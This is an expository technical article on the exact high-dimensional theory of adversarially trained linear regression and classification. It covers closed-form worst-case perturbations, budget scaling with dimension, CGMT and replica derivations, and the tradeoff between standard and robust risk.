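# Exact high-dimensional asymptotics of adversarially trained linear models

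## Adversarial training of linear models when samples and dimensions grow together

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm to its predictions. For each training example, it finds the worst change an attacker could make within a set limit and fits the model to the changed example. The method became popular in image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. It usually makes a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Experiments alone have not established how the sizes of these two effects depend on the amount of data, the size of the model and the strength of the attack.

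As the number of training samples n and the number of input dimensions d grow with their ratio δ = n/d fixed, an adversarially trained linear model's errors on clean and attacked data converge to limits. Solving a small system of equations gives both limits.

### The min-max problem

A linear model gives each of the d input coordinates a weight and predicts from the weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩, where x is the input and θ is the vector of weights. In linear regression, the sum is the prediction of a real number y. In linear classification, where the label y is +1 or −1, the predicted label is the sign of the sum. The product y⟨x, θ⟩, called the margin, is positive when the model labels the point correctly.

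An exact theory also needs a model of the data. For regression, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and outputs y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + noise, where θ₀ is the unknown true weight vector. For classification, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, study both a Gaussian mixture, in which the inputs of the two classes scatter around opposite means +μ and −μ, and a generalized linear model, in which the label is a possibly noisy function of ⟨x, θ₀⟩.

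The attacker adds a vector Δ to the input, subject to a limit ε on its size. Under an ℓ2 limit, ε caps the Euclidean length of Δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it caps the change to any single coordinate. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L over the training points, and adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst losses:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) : ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ ε_train }

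This is a min-max problem. The learner chooses θ, and the attacker, knowing θ, then chooses a separate Δᵢ for every point. The learner simulates this attack during training, using data that nobody has tampered with. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, describe the effect as a kind of smoothing, since the model must fit the same label to every input within distance ε of xᵢ.

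The standard risk is the expected loss on a fresh, unperturbed test point, and the adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker replaces that point with its worst perturbation within a budget ε_test. In classification, the usual measures are standard accuracy and robust accuracy, the shares of test points labeled correctly under the same two conditions. The gap between these accuracies is the share of test points that the model labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) call this gap the boundary error in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*.

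The training budget ε_train is a setting that the learner may tune, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. The test budget ε_test describes the attacker the model will actually face. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani fix ε_test and vary ε_train, which traces a curve of achievable pairs of standard and adversarial risk. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use one ε for both, so their similar-looking plots show how robust accuracy changes as the defense and the attack grow together.

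### Solving the inner maximization

With a linear model, the attacker's problem has a closed-form solution. A perturbation changes the weighted sum by ⟨Δ, θ⟩ and affects the loss in no other way. So the only thing to know is how large that change can get. The answer is ε times the dual norm of the weights, where

‖θ‖∗ = max { ⟨Δ, θ⟩ : ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

The strongest ℓ2 attack perturbs the input along θ, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length ‖θ‖₂. The strongest ℓ∞ attack shifts every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the dual norm is ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, by Hölder's inequality.

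Take the squared loss first, following the derivation that Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give. Write e = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ for the residual and r = ⟨Δ, θ⟩ for the shift. The attacked loss is (e − r)², and r can take any value between −ε‖θ‖∗ and +ε‖θ‖∗. The loss is largest at the end of that interval whose sign is opposite to that of e, where it equals

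(|e| + ε‖θ‖∗)².

Classification is shorter still. The usual losses (logistic, hinge, exponential) decrease as the margin grows, so the attacker simply makes the margin as small as possible. The worst loss is

L( y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖∗ ).

In classification, the direction of the attack depends on the label and on θ, but not on the input, so all training points with the same label move by the same vector. In regression, the direction depends on whether the model's prediction is too high or too low.

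A two-dimensional example illustrates both formulas. Let θ = (3, −4), so ‖θ‖₂ = 5 and ‖θ‖₁ = 7, and let x = (2, 1) and ε = 0.3. Suppose the true output is y = 3 for regression and the label is +1 for classification.

| | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Δ | (0, 0) | (−0.18, 0.24) | (−0.3, 0.3) |
| Input after the attack | (2, 1) | (1.82, 1.24) | (1.7, 1.3) |
| Weighted sum (also the margin) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
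| Squared loss | 1 | (1 + 1.5)² = 6.25 | (1 + 2.1)² = 9.61 |
| Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Of the two attacks, only the ℓ∞ attack flips the label. This is unsurprising at equal ε, because the ℓ∞ limit allows every perturbation that the ℓ2 limit allows, and others.

Both formulas turn the min-max problem into a convex minimization. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that the regression objective then closely resembles ridge regression for ℓ2 attacks and the lasso for ℓ∞ attacks, both older methods that penalize large weights. Deep networks have no such formulas, so training them requires solving the attacker's problem approximately for every example.

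The same formula gives the adversarial risk on test data. With standard Gaussian inputs, the residual on a fresh point is Gaussian with variance s² = σ² + ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖₂², where θ̂ is the trained weight vector and σ² the noise variance. That variance is the standard risk. A Gaussian variable has mean absolute value √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so expanding the square gives, for ℓ2 attacks,

adversarial risk = s² + ε_test²‖θ̂‖₂² + 2√(2/π) · ε_test · s · ‖θ̂‖₂.

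For any d, both risks therefore depend on the trained weights θ̂ only through their length and their distance from the true weights.

### The proportional limit

In textbook statistics, d stays fixed while n grows, so the number of samples per weight increases and the estimation error goes to zero. In the proportional limit, the error does not go to zero because n and d grow together and the number of samples per weight, δ = n/d, stays fixed. At δ = 2, for example, a model with 100 weights has 200 samples, and a model with 10,000 weights has 20,000.

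Ordinary least squares makes the point with a formula. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyzed its risk in this limit. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and δ > 1, the standard risk tends to

σ² + σ²/(δ − 1).

The first term is noise that no method can remove, and the second is estimation error. Each weight has a squared error of roughly σ²/(n − d), which shrinks as the problem grows, but the sum over all d weights stays at σ²/(δ − 1). The estimation error equals the noise variance at two samples per dimension and is still a tenth of it at eleven.

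The risk nevertheless converges to a fixed number, because it depends on the trained weights only through totals such as ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖₂². Each total sums many small contributions whose random fluctuations largely cancel, even though the individual weights stay random. These contributions are not independent, so the law of large numbers does not apply directly. The proofs for adversarial training instead rely mainly on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces the random data matrix with two random vectors. In classification, the risk converges for the same reason, but it depends on three totals: the component of the weights along the true direction, the size of the remainder, and the dual norm of the weights.

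The asymptotic predictions are fairly accurate at moderate dimensions. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani ran gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions and got risks close to the predicted curves. Taheri and colleagues found tight agreement in only 200 dimensions, averaging over 20 runs.

Ribeiro and Schön show that, for any data distribution, the adversarial risk lies between one and two times s² + ε_test²‖θ̂‖∗², where s² is again the standard risk. This bound is enough to decide whether the adversarial risk stays finite or blows up as dimensions are added, but it is too coarse for finer comparisons. For example, if a larger training budget raises s² by 20 percent and shrinks the weights by 20 percent, the bound cannot determine whether the adversarial risk went up or down. The Gaussian formula above can, because it gives the risk exactly. In the Gaussian case, the adversarial risk is never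 more than 1 + √(2/π), or about 1.80, times s² + ε_test²‖θ̂‖∗².

Other bounds in learning theory hold for all models in a class at once. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) describe the guidance from these bounds as mainly qualitative and use exact limits to quantify it. The exact formulas rely on an assumption about the data and may not hold when the inputs are not Gaussian, unlike a bound that holds for every distribution.

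### How budgets must scale with dimension

As d grows, a badly chosen attack budget makes the problem trivial, because the attack either has no effect in the limit or defeats every model. The closed-form solution shows where the boundary between these cases lies. For inputs with unit variance in each coordinate and weights with ‖θ‖₂ = 1, the clean margin is typically of order 1, whatever the dimension.

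An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖θ‖₂ = ε. A constant budget therefore stays meaningful at any dimension.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖θ‖₁. For weights spread over all coordinates, ‖θ‖₁ grows like √d, and it is about 0.8√d if the weights look Gaussian. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.05, the margin drops by 0.4 in 100 dimensions, which flips about 31 percent of the predictions of a classifier that makes no errors on clean data. In 10,000 dimensions the same budget lowers the margin by 4, and fewer than one point in ten thousand is still classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budget therefore has to shrink like 1/√d to keep the problem non-trivial, so Taheri and colleagues write it as ε/√d with ε constant.

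*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) states how the attack budget should scale with dimension for general norms. For inputs with unit variance, the rule gives an ℓp budget of order d^(1/p − 1/2). An attack with a budget of smaller order has a negligible effect, while one with a budget of larger order can flip any label.

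Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive the scaling of the attack budget from the data instead of the weights. In a Gaussian mixture, an attacker who can shift inputs by 2μ can turn one class into the other, and then no classifier can beat guessing. So they set the budget to a constant multiple of the size of μ in the attack's norm. This gives the same rule as before when the mean is spread evenly over all coordinates. If the classes differ in only a few coordinates, the ℓ∞ budget need not shrink as the dimension grows.

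The loss in regression is unbounded, so an attack with a fixed ℓ∞ budget can increase the risk without limit. Ribeiro and Schön construct a case with d features, each only weakly related to the output. The best predictor gives every feature the weight 1/√d. Its standard risk is 1/d, which goes to zero as d grows. But its weight vector θ has ‖θ‖₁ = √d, so its adversarial risk under a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows in proportion to d.

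All this assumes that the signal strength, meaning the length of θ₀ relative to the noise or the distance between the class means, stays constant as d grows. Otherwise the task would become trivial or hopeless even without an attack. The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the inputs. Dividing every input by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the same ε ten times as powerful. Papers in this field normalize their inputs differently, so their attack budgets are comparable only after conversion.

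### Interpolation, overparameterization and double descent

A model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly. It is overparameterized when it has more trainable parameters than training samples, which for a linear model means δ < 1. In regression, infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. Under adversarial training, an exact fit has zero residuals and worst-case loss ε²‖θ‖∗², so the best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that this interpolator minimizes the adversarial training loss over all weight vectors when ε_train is below a certain threshold. In classification, even the worst-case training loss can reach zero if some linear classifier still separates the training points under every allowed perturbation (robust separability).

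In double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) presented this curve as an extension of the U-shaped curve in textbooks. At the threshold, the model can barely fit every sample, including the noise, so small errors in the data cause large changes in the weights. In a larger model, training can select a smoother solution with smaller weights, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

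Least squares shows the peak clearly, since σ²/(δ − 1) diverges as δ falls to 1. With a true weight vector of length 1 and σ² = 1, the limiting risk is 2 at δ = 2, 11 at δ = 1.1, 10.1 at δ = 0.9 and 2.5 at δ = 0.5. The risk falls again past the peak, but never below its level with plentiful data, so double descent does not guarantee that larger models do better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the curve has been derived rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but a complete theory is still missing.

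### The questions behind the theory

Earlier findings on adversarial training were hard to reconcile. In experiments with neural networks, it usually lowers standard accuracy but can raise it when there are very few training samples. Researchers constructed some problems in which no predictor is best on both clean and attacked data, even with unlimited samples, and found others in which this conflict appears only because data are scarce. Even for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, simulations by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi with ℓ∞ attacks showed standard accuracy falling, rising and falling again as the attack budget increased, and the shape of the curve changed with δ.

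Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani therefore asked what tradeoff between the two risks is unavoidable for any method, how close adversarial training comes to it with finite data, and how the amount of data and overparameterization change the answer. Taheri and colleagues also asked how the choice of loss function matters and what separate roles the two budgets, ε_train and ε_test, play. The budgets matter in practice because anyone training such a model against an attacker of strength ε_test has to decide whether to set ε_train equal to, below or above ε_test.

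## How the exact error formulas are derived

Once the attacker's problem is solved, adversarial training of a linear model means minimizing a convex function of d weights. This function depends on the n × d random entries of the data matrix. The exact theory replaces the minimization with a deterministic optimization over a few numbers. Most proofs make this replacement with a theorem about Gaussian matrices. Statistical physicists reach the same kind of equations by a less rigorous calculation.

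### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) links two optimization problems. The primary problem contains an n × d matrix G of independent standard Gaussian entries:

P = min over w, max over u: uᵀGw + ψ(w, u).

Here w has d entries, u has n, and the function ψ does not depend on G. The auxiliary problem has two independent standard Gaussian vectors in place of the matrix, g with n entries and h with d:

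A = min over w, max over u: ‖w‖₂ gᵀu + ‖u‖₂ hᵀw + ψ(w, u).

In the primary problem, every entry of w interacts with every entry of u. In the auxiliary problem, each vector affects the other's random term only through its length, so the problem can often be solved by hand.

The mathematician Yehoram Gordon proved a one-sided link between such problems in the 1980s. If w and u range over closed, bounded sets and ψ is continuous, then for every number c

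Pr(P < c) ≤ 2 Pr(A ≤ c).

Therefore, if A almost never falls below some value, P almost never does either. Gordon's proof compares the two objectives as random functions of w and u. The primary objective has half the variance of the auxiliary one, so Gordon first adds an independent Gaussian number times ‖w‖₂‖u‖₂ to it. The variances then match, but the primary objective's values at different w are more strongly correlated. Its minimum over w is therefore less likely to be unusually low, so P tends to be the higher of the two. Removing the extra term afterward introduces the factor of 2.

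The matching upper bound needs convexity. Mihailo Stojnic had the idea of combining Gordon's inequality with convexity, in order to analyze the lasso. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, turned it into a general theorem. Suppose that both sets are convex and that ψ is convex in w and concave in u. The minimum and maximum in the primary problem can then trade places, and Gordon's inequality applied to −P supplies the missing bound. Together, the two bounds give

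Pr(|P − c| > t) ≤ 2 Pr(|A − c| ≥ t) for every c and every t > 0.

This holds for every n and d. If A settles near a constant as the problem grows, P settles near the same constant.

The inequality only concerns the minimum value, but a model's test error depends on the minimizer, so a further argument is needed. Suppose the auxiliary minimizer has a length close to some α\*, and that forcing w to have a clearly different length raises A by a fixed amount. The vectors with the wrong length form a nonconvex set, but Gordon's one-sided bound still applies to it. The primary minimum over this set therefore stays above the overall primary minimum, so the primary minimizer must also have a length close to α\*. The two minimizers are still different vectors, and they share only summary quantities such as length.

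### Ordinary least squares as a worked example

Write w = θ − θ₀ for the error in the weights, z for the vector of noise values and X for the data matrix. The residuals are then z − Xw. Minimizing the length of this vector gives the same weights as minimizing the sum of squares. The length of a vector is also its largest inner product with any vector of length at most 1, so least squares solves

min over w, max over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1: uᵀXw − uᵀz.

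This is a primary problem with G = X and ψ = −uᵀz. (The theorem requires a bounded set for w, so a full proof confines w to a large ball and shows that the solution lies inside it.) The auxiliary problem is

min over w, max over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1: ‖w‖₂ gᵀu + ‖u‖₂ hᵀw − uᵀz.

Fix the length of w at α. The best u points along αg − z, and the best w points away from h. What remains is to minimize, over α alone,

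‖αg − z‖₂ − α‖h‖₂.

The n entries of αg − z each have variance α² + σ², so its length is close to √n·√(α² + σ²). The length of h is close to √d. Dividing by √d leaves

√δ·√(α² + σ²) − α.

Its derivative is zero when δα² = α² + σ², which for δ > 1 gives

α² = σ²/(δ − 1).

Hastie and colleagues found this same estimation error by other methods. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) derives it as a special case of a theorem for general convex losses and regularizers.

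At δ = 2 and σ = 1, the function has its minimum of 1 at α = 1, and it is about 1.08 at α = 0.5 and 1.16 at α = 2. In 10,000 dimensions, where √d = 100, the least-squares residual vector is therefore about 100 long. Any weight vector at distance 0.5 from the truth leaves a residual vector at least about 108 long, so it cannot be the solution. In general, the minimum is σ√(δ − 1), which corresponds to the textbook residual sum of squares, σ²(n − d).

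For δ < 1, the function drops below zero once α² exceeds δσ²/(1 − δ). The best u is then the zero vector, and the objective is zero for every larger α. These values of α correspond to the many weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly. The calculation does not determine a unique solution until the objective includes a regularizer or an attack.

### Adversarial regression in four steps

Javanmard and colleagues apply the same method to regression under ℓ2 attacks. V is the length of θ₀, and ε is the training budget.

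The first step is to solve the attacker's maximization, which turns the objective into (1/2d) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + ε‖θ‖₂)², where eᵢ is the residual of training point i. The factor 1/2d does not affect the minimizer.

The data matrix now sits inside absolute values and squares, but the theorem allows it to appear only as uᵀXw. Javanmard and colleagues therefore use duality: they treat the residuals as free variables and enforce e = z − Xw with a vector u of Lagrange multipliers, one for each training point. This gives

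min over w and e, max over u: (1/√d) uᵀ(Xw − z + e) + (1/2d) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + ε‖θ₀ + w‖₂)².

The objective again has a maximum in it, shortly after the attacker's maximum has gone, but it is now linear in X.

The auxiliary problem replaces uᵀXw with ‖w‖₂ gᵀu + ‖u‖₂ hᵀw and leaves everything else unchanged. Once e is set to its optimal value, the rest of the objective is convex in w and concave in u, as the theorem requires.

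The last step, by far the longest, eliminates the vectors and keeps only their lengths. Expanding the square in the objective shows why this is harder than for ordinary regularized regression:

‖e‖₂² + 2ε‖e‖₁‖θ₀ + w‖₂ + nε²‖θ₀ + w‖₂².

The middle term multiplies the residuals by the norm of the weights, so the objective cannot be split into a loss that depends on e and a penalty that depends on w. An ordinary regularized objective is a sum of two such parts, and each can be handled separately. The 2016 theorem of Thrampoulidis and colleagues covers all such sums with four scalars, using one function to summarize the loss and the noise and another to summarize the penalty and the true weights.

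Javanmard and colleagues avoid the product by using a convex conjugate. They rewrite the whole attacked loss as the maximum, over a new vector q, of qᵀw minus a term that depends only on q and e. The error w then appears only linearly and through its length, so its best direction is easy to find. The length of q becomes a fifth scalar.

| Scalar | Definition | What it measures at the solution |
|---|---|---|
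| α | Length of w | Distance between the trained and true weights; the standard risk is σ² + α² |
| β | Length of u | Size of the multipliers; without an attack, β² is δ times the mean squared training residual |
| γ | Length of q | Strength of the attack term's pull on the weights toward zero |
| τ_g | Length of (αg − z + e)/√d | How far training moves the residuals from the values they would have on fresh data |
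| τ_h | Length of βh/√d + q | Combined pull on the weights from random variation in the data and from the attack |

The last two scalars come from an algebraic identity. Any positive number x equals the minimum of x²/(2τ) + τ/2 over τ > 0, which is reached at τ = x. Javanmard and colleagues use this identity to replace lengths with squared lengths, which are easier to work with.

The remaining random quantities are lengths and averages that converge to constants as the problem grows. The limiting objective is

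δ·S + βτ_g/2 − ατ_h/2 − α(β² + γ²)/(2τ_h) + γ√(V² + α²β²/τ_h²),

to be minimized over α and τ_g and maximized over β, γ and τ_h. Here S is the contribution of the residuals per training point. It depends on α, γ, the ratio τ_g/β, the noise level, the budget and δ. The objective is convex in the first pair of variables and concave in the other three, so gradient descent solves it quickly. As a check, setting ε = 0 forces γ to zero. Eliminating the two τ variables then leaves β(√δ·√(α² + σ²) − α) − β²/2, which for δ > 1 has the same solution for α as the least-squares problem above.

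The adversarial risk also depends on the length of the trained weights, which can be found from γ. At the solution, γ = δε(a + ε‖θ̂‖₂), where a is the mean absolute training residual. Solving this for ‖θ̂‖₂ and substituting it and α into the Gaussian risk formula gives the limiting adversarial risk for any test budget.

Finding the best direction of w requires exchanging a minimum and a maximum in the auxiliary problem. This problem is not obviously convex in w and concave in u, so Javanmard and colleagues justify the exchange through the primary problem, which is.

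### What training does to a single residual

The term S comes from solving a small problem for each training point:

M(x; κ) = min over v: (x − v)²/(2κ) + ℓ(v).

This is a smoothed version of the loss ℓ, called its Moreau envelope. Here x behaves like the residual a training point would have if the model were trained without it, and the minimizing v behaves like the point's residual when it is included in training. The parameter κ = τ_g/β determines how far one point can move the fit toward itself.

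For the squared loss ℓ(v) = v²/2, the solution is v = x/(1 + κ), and for least squares κ = 1/(δ − 1). Training therefore multiplies each residual by 1 − 1/δ, which is one half at two samples per dimension (δ = 2).

The adversarial training loss, (|v| + c)²/2 with c = ε‖θ̂‖₂, has a kink at v = 0. If |x| is at most κc, the solution is v = 0. Otherwise |v| = (|x| − κc)/(1 + κ). So an adversarially trained regression fits a positive share of its training points exactly, even when it has more samples than weights. The full formula for S contains error functions because it integrates the Gaussian distribution up to this threshold.

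Near zero, the envelope is the parabola x²/(2κ) + c²/2, so it has no kink. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed in 2016 that, under mild conditions, averaging the envelope over the Gaussian part of x makes it strictly convex even when the loss is not. Javanmard and colleagues use this strict convexity to prove that the limiting problem has only one solution for α.

### What changes for classification

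In classification, the worst-case loss is L(y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖∗), so the norm of the weights again appears inside the loss. Taheri and colleagues replace the margin reduction ε‖θ‖∗ with a new variable and use a multiplier to enforce their equality. The loss then acts on the margin minus a single number, and it enters the limiting problem only through the average of its Moreau envelope. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − v), the envelope with parameter κ is zero for x ≥ 1, (1 − x)²/(2κ) for x between 1 − κ and 1, and 1 − x − κ/2 for smaller x. Using the logistic loss instead changes only the envelope in this calculation.

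Generalized linear models present a separate difficulty because the labels depend on the inputs, though only through ⟨x, θ₀⟩, which makes ψ depend on the data matrix. This does not happen in regression, where the noise is independent of the inputs. Taheri and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part along θ₀ and a remainder. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the component of an input orthogonal to θ₀ is independent of its label, so they can apply the theorem to the remainder alone. Correlated inputs first need a linear change of coordinates.

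This split produces two of the three summary statistics of a classifier: the component m along the true direction and the length α of the remainder. The third is the dual norm. For two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates and means of length 1, the robust accuracy tends to

F( (m − ε_test‖θ̂‖∗) / √(m² + α²) ),

where F is the standard normal distribution function and the three statistics stand for their limits. If m = α = 1, for example, standard accuracy is 76 percent, and an ℓ2 attack with ε_test = 0.3 lowers it to 66 percent.

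The limiting problem has eight scalars for ℓ∞ attacks when the input coordinates are uncorrelated, and nine for ℓ2 attacks with general covariance. Taheri and colleagues set its derivatives to zero and solve the resulting equations by iteration.

### The replica route

Physicists developed the replica method to study disordered materials, in which many particles interact through random forces. In a learning problem, the weights correspond to the particles, and the training data supply the randomness. The calculation assigns each weight vector a probability proportional to exp(−b · training loss). As b grows, the distribution concentrates on the minimizer, and the minimum loss can be computed from the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z.

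The average of log Z over random data is hard to compute directly. The replica method uses the identity

E[log Z] = lim as k → 0 of (E[Zᵏ] − 1)/k.

For a whole number k, Zᵏ describes k copies of the model, called replicas, that share the same training data. With Gaussian inputs, the copies' predictions are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the inner products of the copies' weight vectors with one another and with θ₀. The average over the data therefore depends on the weights only through these few inner products, plus the dual norm if the attack requires it. In high dimensions, the set of values that contributes most to the integral determines the result. Physicists then assume that all pairs of copies have the same inner product (replica symmetry) and let k go to zero. Setting derivatives to zero gives equations for the few numbers that remain.

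These equations are called self-consistent because each unknown helps determine the others. For regression without a regularizer or an attack, they are

α² = δκ² · E[M′(αG + Z; κ)²] and α = δκ · E[M′(αG + Z; κ) · G],

where G is now a single standard Gaussian variable, Z a noise value and M′ the derivative of the Moreau envelope with respect to x. The error size α determines how large residuals on fresh data are, and those residuals in turn determine α. With the squared loss, the second equation gives κ = 1/(δ − 1), and the first becomes α² = (α² + σ²)/δ. Starting from zero at δ = 2 and σ = 1 and applying this rule repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on toward the correct value of 1.

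Several steps of the replica method are unproven. A formula derived for whole numbers k must still hold as k goes to zero, the order of the limits must not matter, and the symmetry assumption must be correct. For convex losses, the symmetry assumption is plausible because the copies can gather in only one region of good solutions.

Mathematicians have proved results of this kind in two main ways. One uses approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose error after each step follows a simple recursion in the proportional limit. If the algorithm converges to the minimizer, the fixed point of the recursion is the minimizer's error. According to a 2014 paper by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari derived the first exact formulas for the error of the lasso, and Mohsen Bayati and Montanari later proved them using approximate message passing.

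The other way to derive the formulas is to use the CGMT. Setting the derivatives of its scalar problem to zero gives self-consistent equations like the ones above. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived such equations in 2016. Their equations agree with those Donoho and Montanari had proved for regression without a regularizer, but don't require the loss to be smooth and strongly convex.

### Non-convex objectives

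Without convexity, the argument gives only Gordon's one-sided bound. For example, the smallest singular value of an n × d Gaussian matrix G with n > d is the minimum of ‖Gw‖₂ over the unit sphere, which is not a convex set. The minimum of the auxiliary problem is ‖g‖₂ − ‖h‖₂, or about √n − √d, and Gordon's inequality shows that the singular value is unlikely to be much smaller than this. It is not much larger either, but the proof of that comes from random matrix theory.

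Neural networks with trainable hidden layers are harder to analyze because their training loss is not convex in the weights. Even where Gordon's inequality applies, a lower bound on the training loss does not determine which solution training will find, so it does not give the test error. Convexity is sufficient for the two-sided bound, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the bound would also hold in any problem where another argument justifies swapping the minimum and maximum. Replica calculations are also possible without convexity, but their symmetry assumption may then fail, and they usually lack a proof.

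### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The theorem also requires Gaussian inputs, but there is reason to expect similar results for other distributions. A prediction is a sum of many contributions, one per coordinate, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian if the coordinates are independent and no small group of them dominates. Universality means that the limiting errors are the same for a whole family of input distributions.

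Taheri and colleagues tested this for adversarial training. They kept the two class means but replaced the Gaussian noise in each coordinate with a random choice between +1 and −1. With ℓ∞ attacks and both budgets set to 1 (before the scaling by 1/√d), the simulated standard and adversarial errors matched the curves computed for Gaussian data. They conjectured that the formulas hold for all sub-Gaussian inputs, meaning those whose extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian.

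In ordinary training, formulas derived for Gaussian data have also been accurate for some non-Gaussian data. In 2016, Thrampoulidis and colleagues simulated regression with an absolute-value loss and an ℓ1 penalty in 768 dimensions. Their Gaussian predictions remained accurate when the entries of the data matrix were random signs, at δ = 0.7 and δ = 1.2. For ridge-regularized regression with smooth losses, Noureddine El Karoui had proved the same formulas for a wider class of data matrices with independent entries.

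All these examples keep the entries of the noise or of the data matrix independent, and the error formulas depend on this. If the columns of the data matrix are instead exactly orthogonal, with the same average size as before, the estimation error of least squares is σ²/δ rather than σ²/(δ − 1), which is half as large at two samples per dimension. The CGMT can be adapted to random orthogonal matrices, but it gives different formulas. Features that a nonlinear function computes from the inputs are not independent either, so theories of random features models use a separate property, Gaussian equivalence.

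## Linear regression: the best possible tradeoff between standard and adversarial risk

With unlimited data, a learner could recover the true weights θ₀ exactly, which give the lowest standard risk of any linear predictor. Other weights give lower adversarial risk. Javanmard and colleagues calculated how much a linear predictor's standard risk must rise for a given reduction in adversarial risk. The resulting Pareto frontier is the set of pairs of standard and adversarial risk at which neither can fall without the other rising. It depends only on the data distribution and the test budget, so it limits every method that produces a linear predictor, regardless of data or computing power.

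### Shrinking the true weights

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε at test time. The formula derived earlier then applies:

adversarial risk = s² + ε²‖θ‖₂² + 2kεs‖θ‖₂,

where s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂² is the standard risk and k = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

Both risks depend only on the length of θ and its distance from θ₀. Among all vectors of a given length, the one pointing along θ₀ is the closest to θ₀, so it has the lowest standard and adversarial risks. Any vector longer than θ₀ has higher risks of both kinds than θ₀. Every predictor on the frontier therefore has the form cθ₀, with c between 0 and 1.

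To find c, Javanmard and colleagues minimize λ · (standard risk) + (adversarial risk), where λ ≥ 0 sets the importance of clean data. Both risks are convex in θ, so varying λ traces out the frontier. Setting the gradient to zero gives c = 1/(1 + γ), where γ solves the pair of equations

γ = (ε² + kεA) / (1 + λ + kε/A) and A = √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²) / V.

Here V is the length of θ₀, and A is the ratio of s to the length of the shrunken weights. A very large λ gives c = 1, which recovers the true weights. At λ = 0, only adversarial risk counts.

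Javanmard and colleagues plot the frontier for V = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. At λ = 0, iterating the equations from γ = 0 gives γ values of 0.46, 0.68, 0.80 and so on, approaching 0.933, so adversarial risk is lowest at c ≈ 0.517.

| Shrinkage factor c | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | 1 | 2.048 |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 1.934 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 1.851 |
| 0.7 | 1.090 | 1.796 |
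| 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 |
| 0.25 | 1.563 | 1.827 |
| 0 (always predict zero) | 2 | 2 |

The frontier runs from c = 1 to c ≈ 0.517. Shrinking the weights further raises both risks. Always predicting zero is therefore not on the frontier, although it has a slightly lower adversarial risk than the true weights.

Shrinking the weights by a fifth raises the standard risk by 4 percent and achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in adversarial risk. Achieving the remaining third raises the standard risk by almost five times as much.

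### When predicting zero is best

At larger budgets, the best c falls to zero. Near c = 0, raising c a little lowers s² at a rate of 2V² and raises the last term of the adversarial risk at a rate of 2kεV√(V² + σ²). The remaining term, ε²c²V², has zero slope there. Because the adversarial risk is convex, zero is the best choice overall as soon as the second rate is at least as large as the first, which happens when

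ε ≥ √(π/2) · V / √(V² + σ²).

For V = σ = 1, the threshold is about 0.886. At that budget, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 3.2, compared with 2 for the zero predictor.

The threshold never exceeds √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, however strong the signal. This is small compared with a typical input: in 10,000 dimensions, inputs have length of about 100, so an attack of about 1.3 percent of that length makes every linear predictor useless. Such a small attack is enough because all of it is in the one direction that changes the prediction. The threshold is even lower when the signal is weak, for example 0.125 for V = 0.1 and σ = 1.

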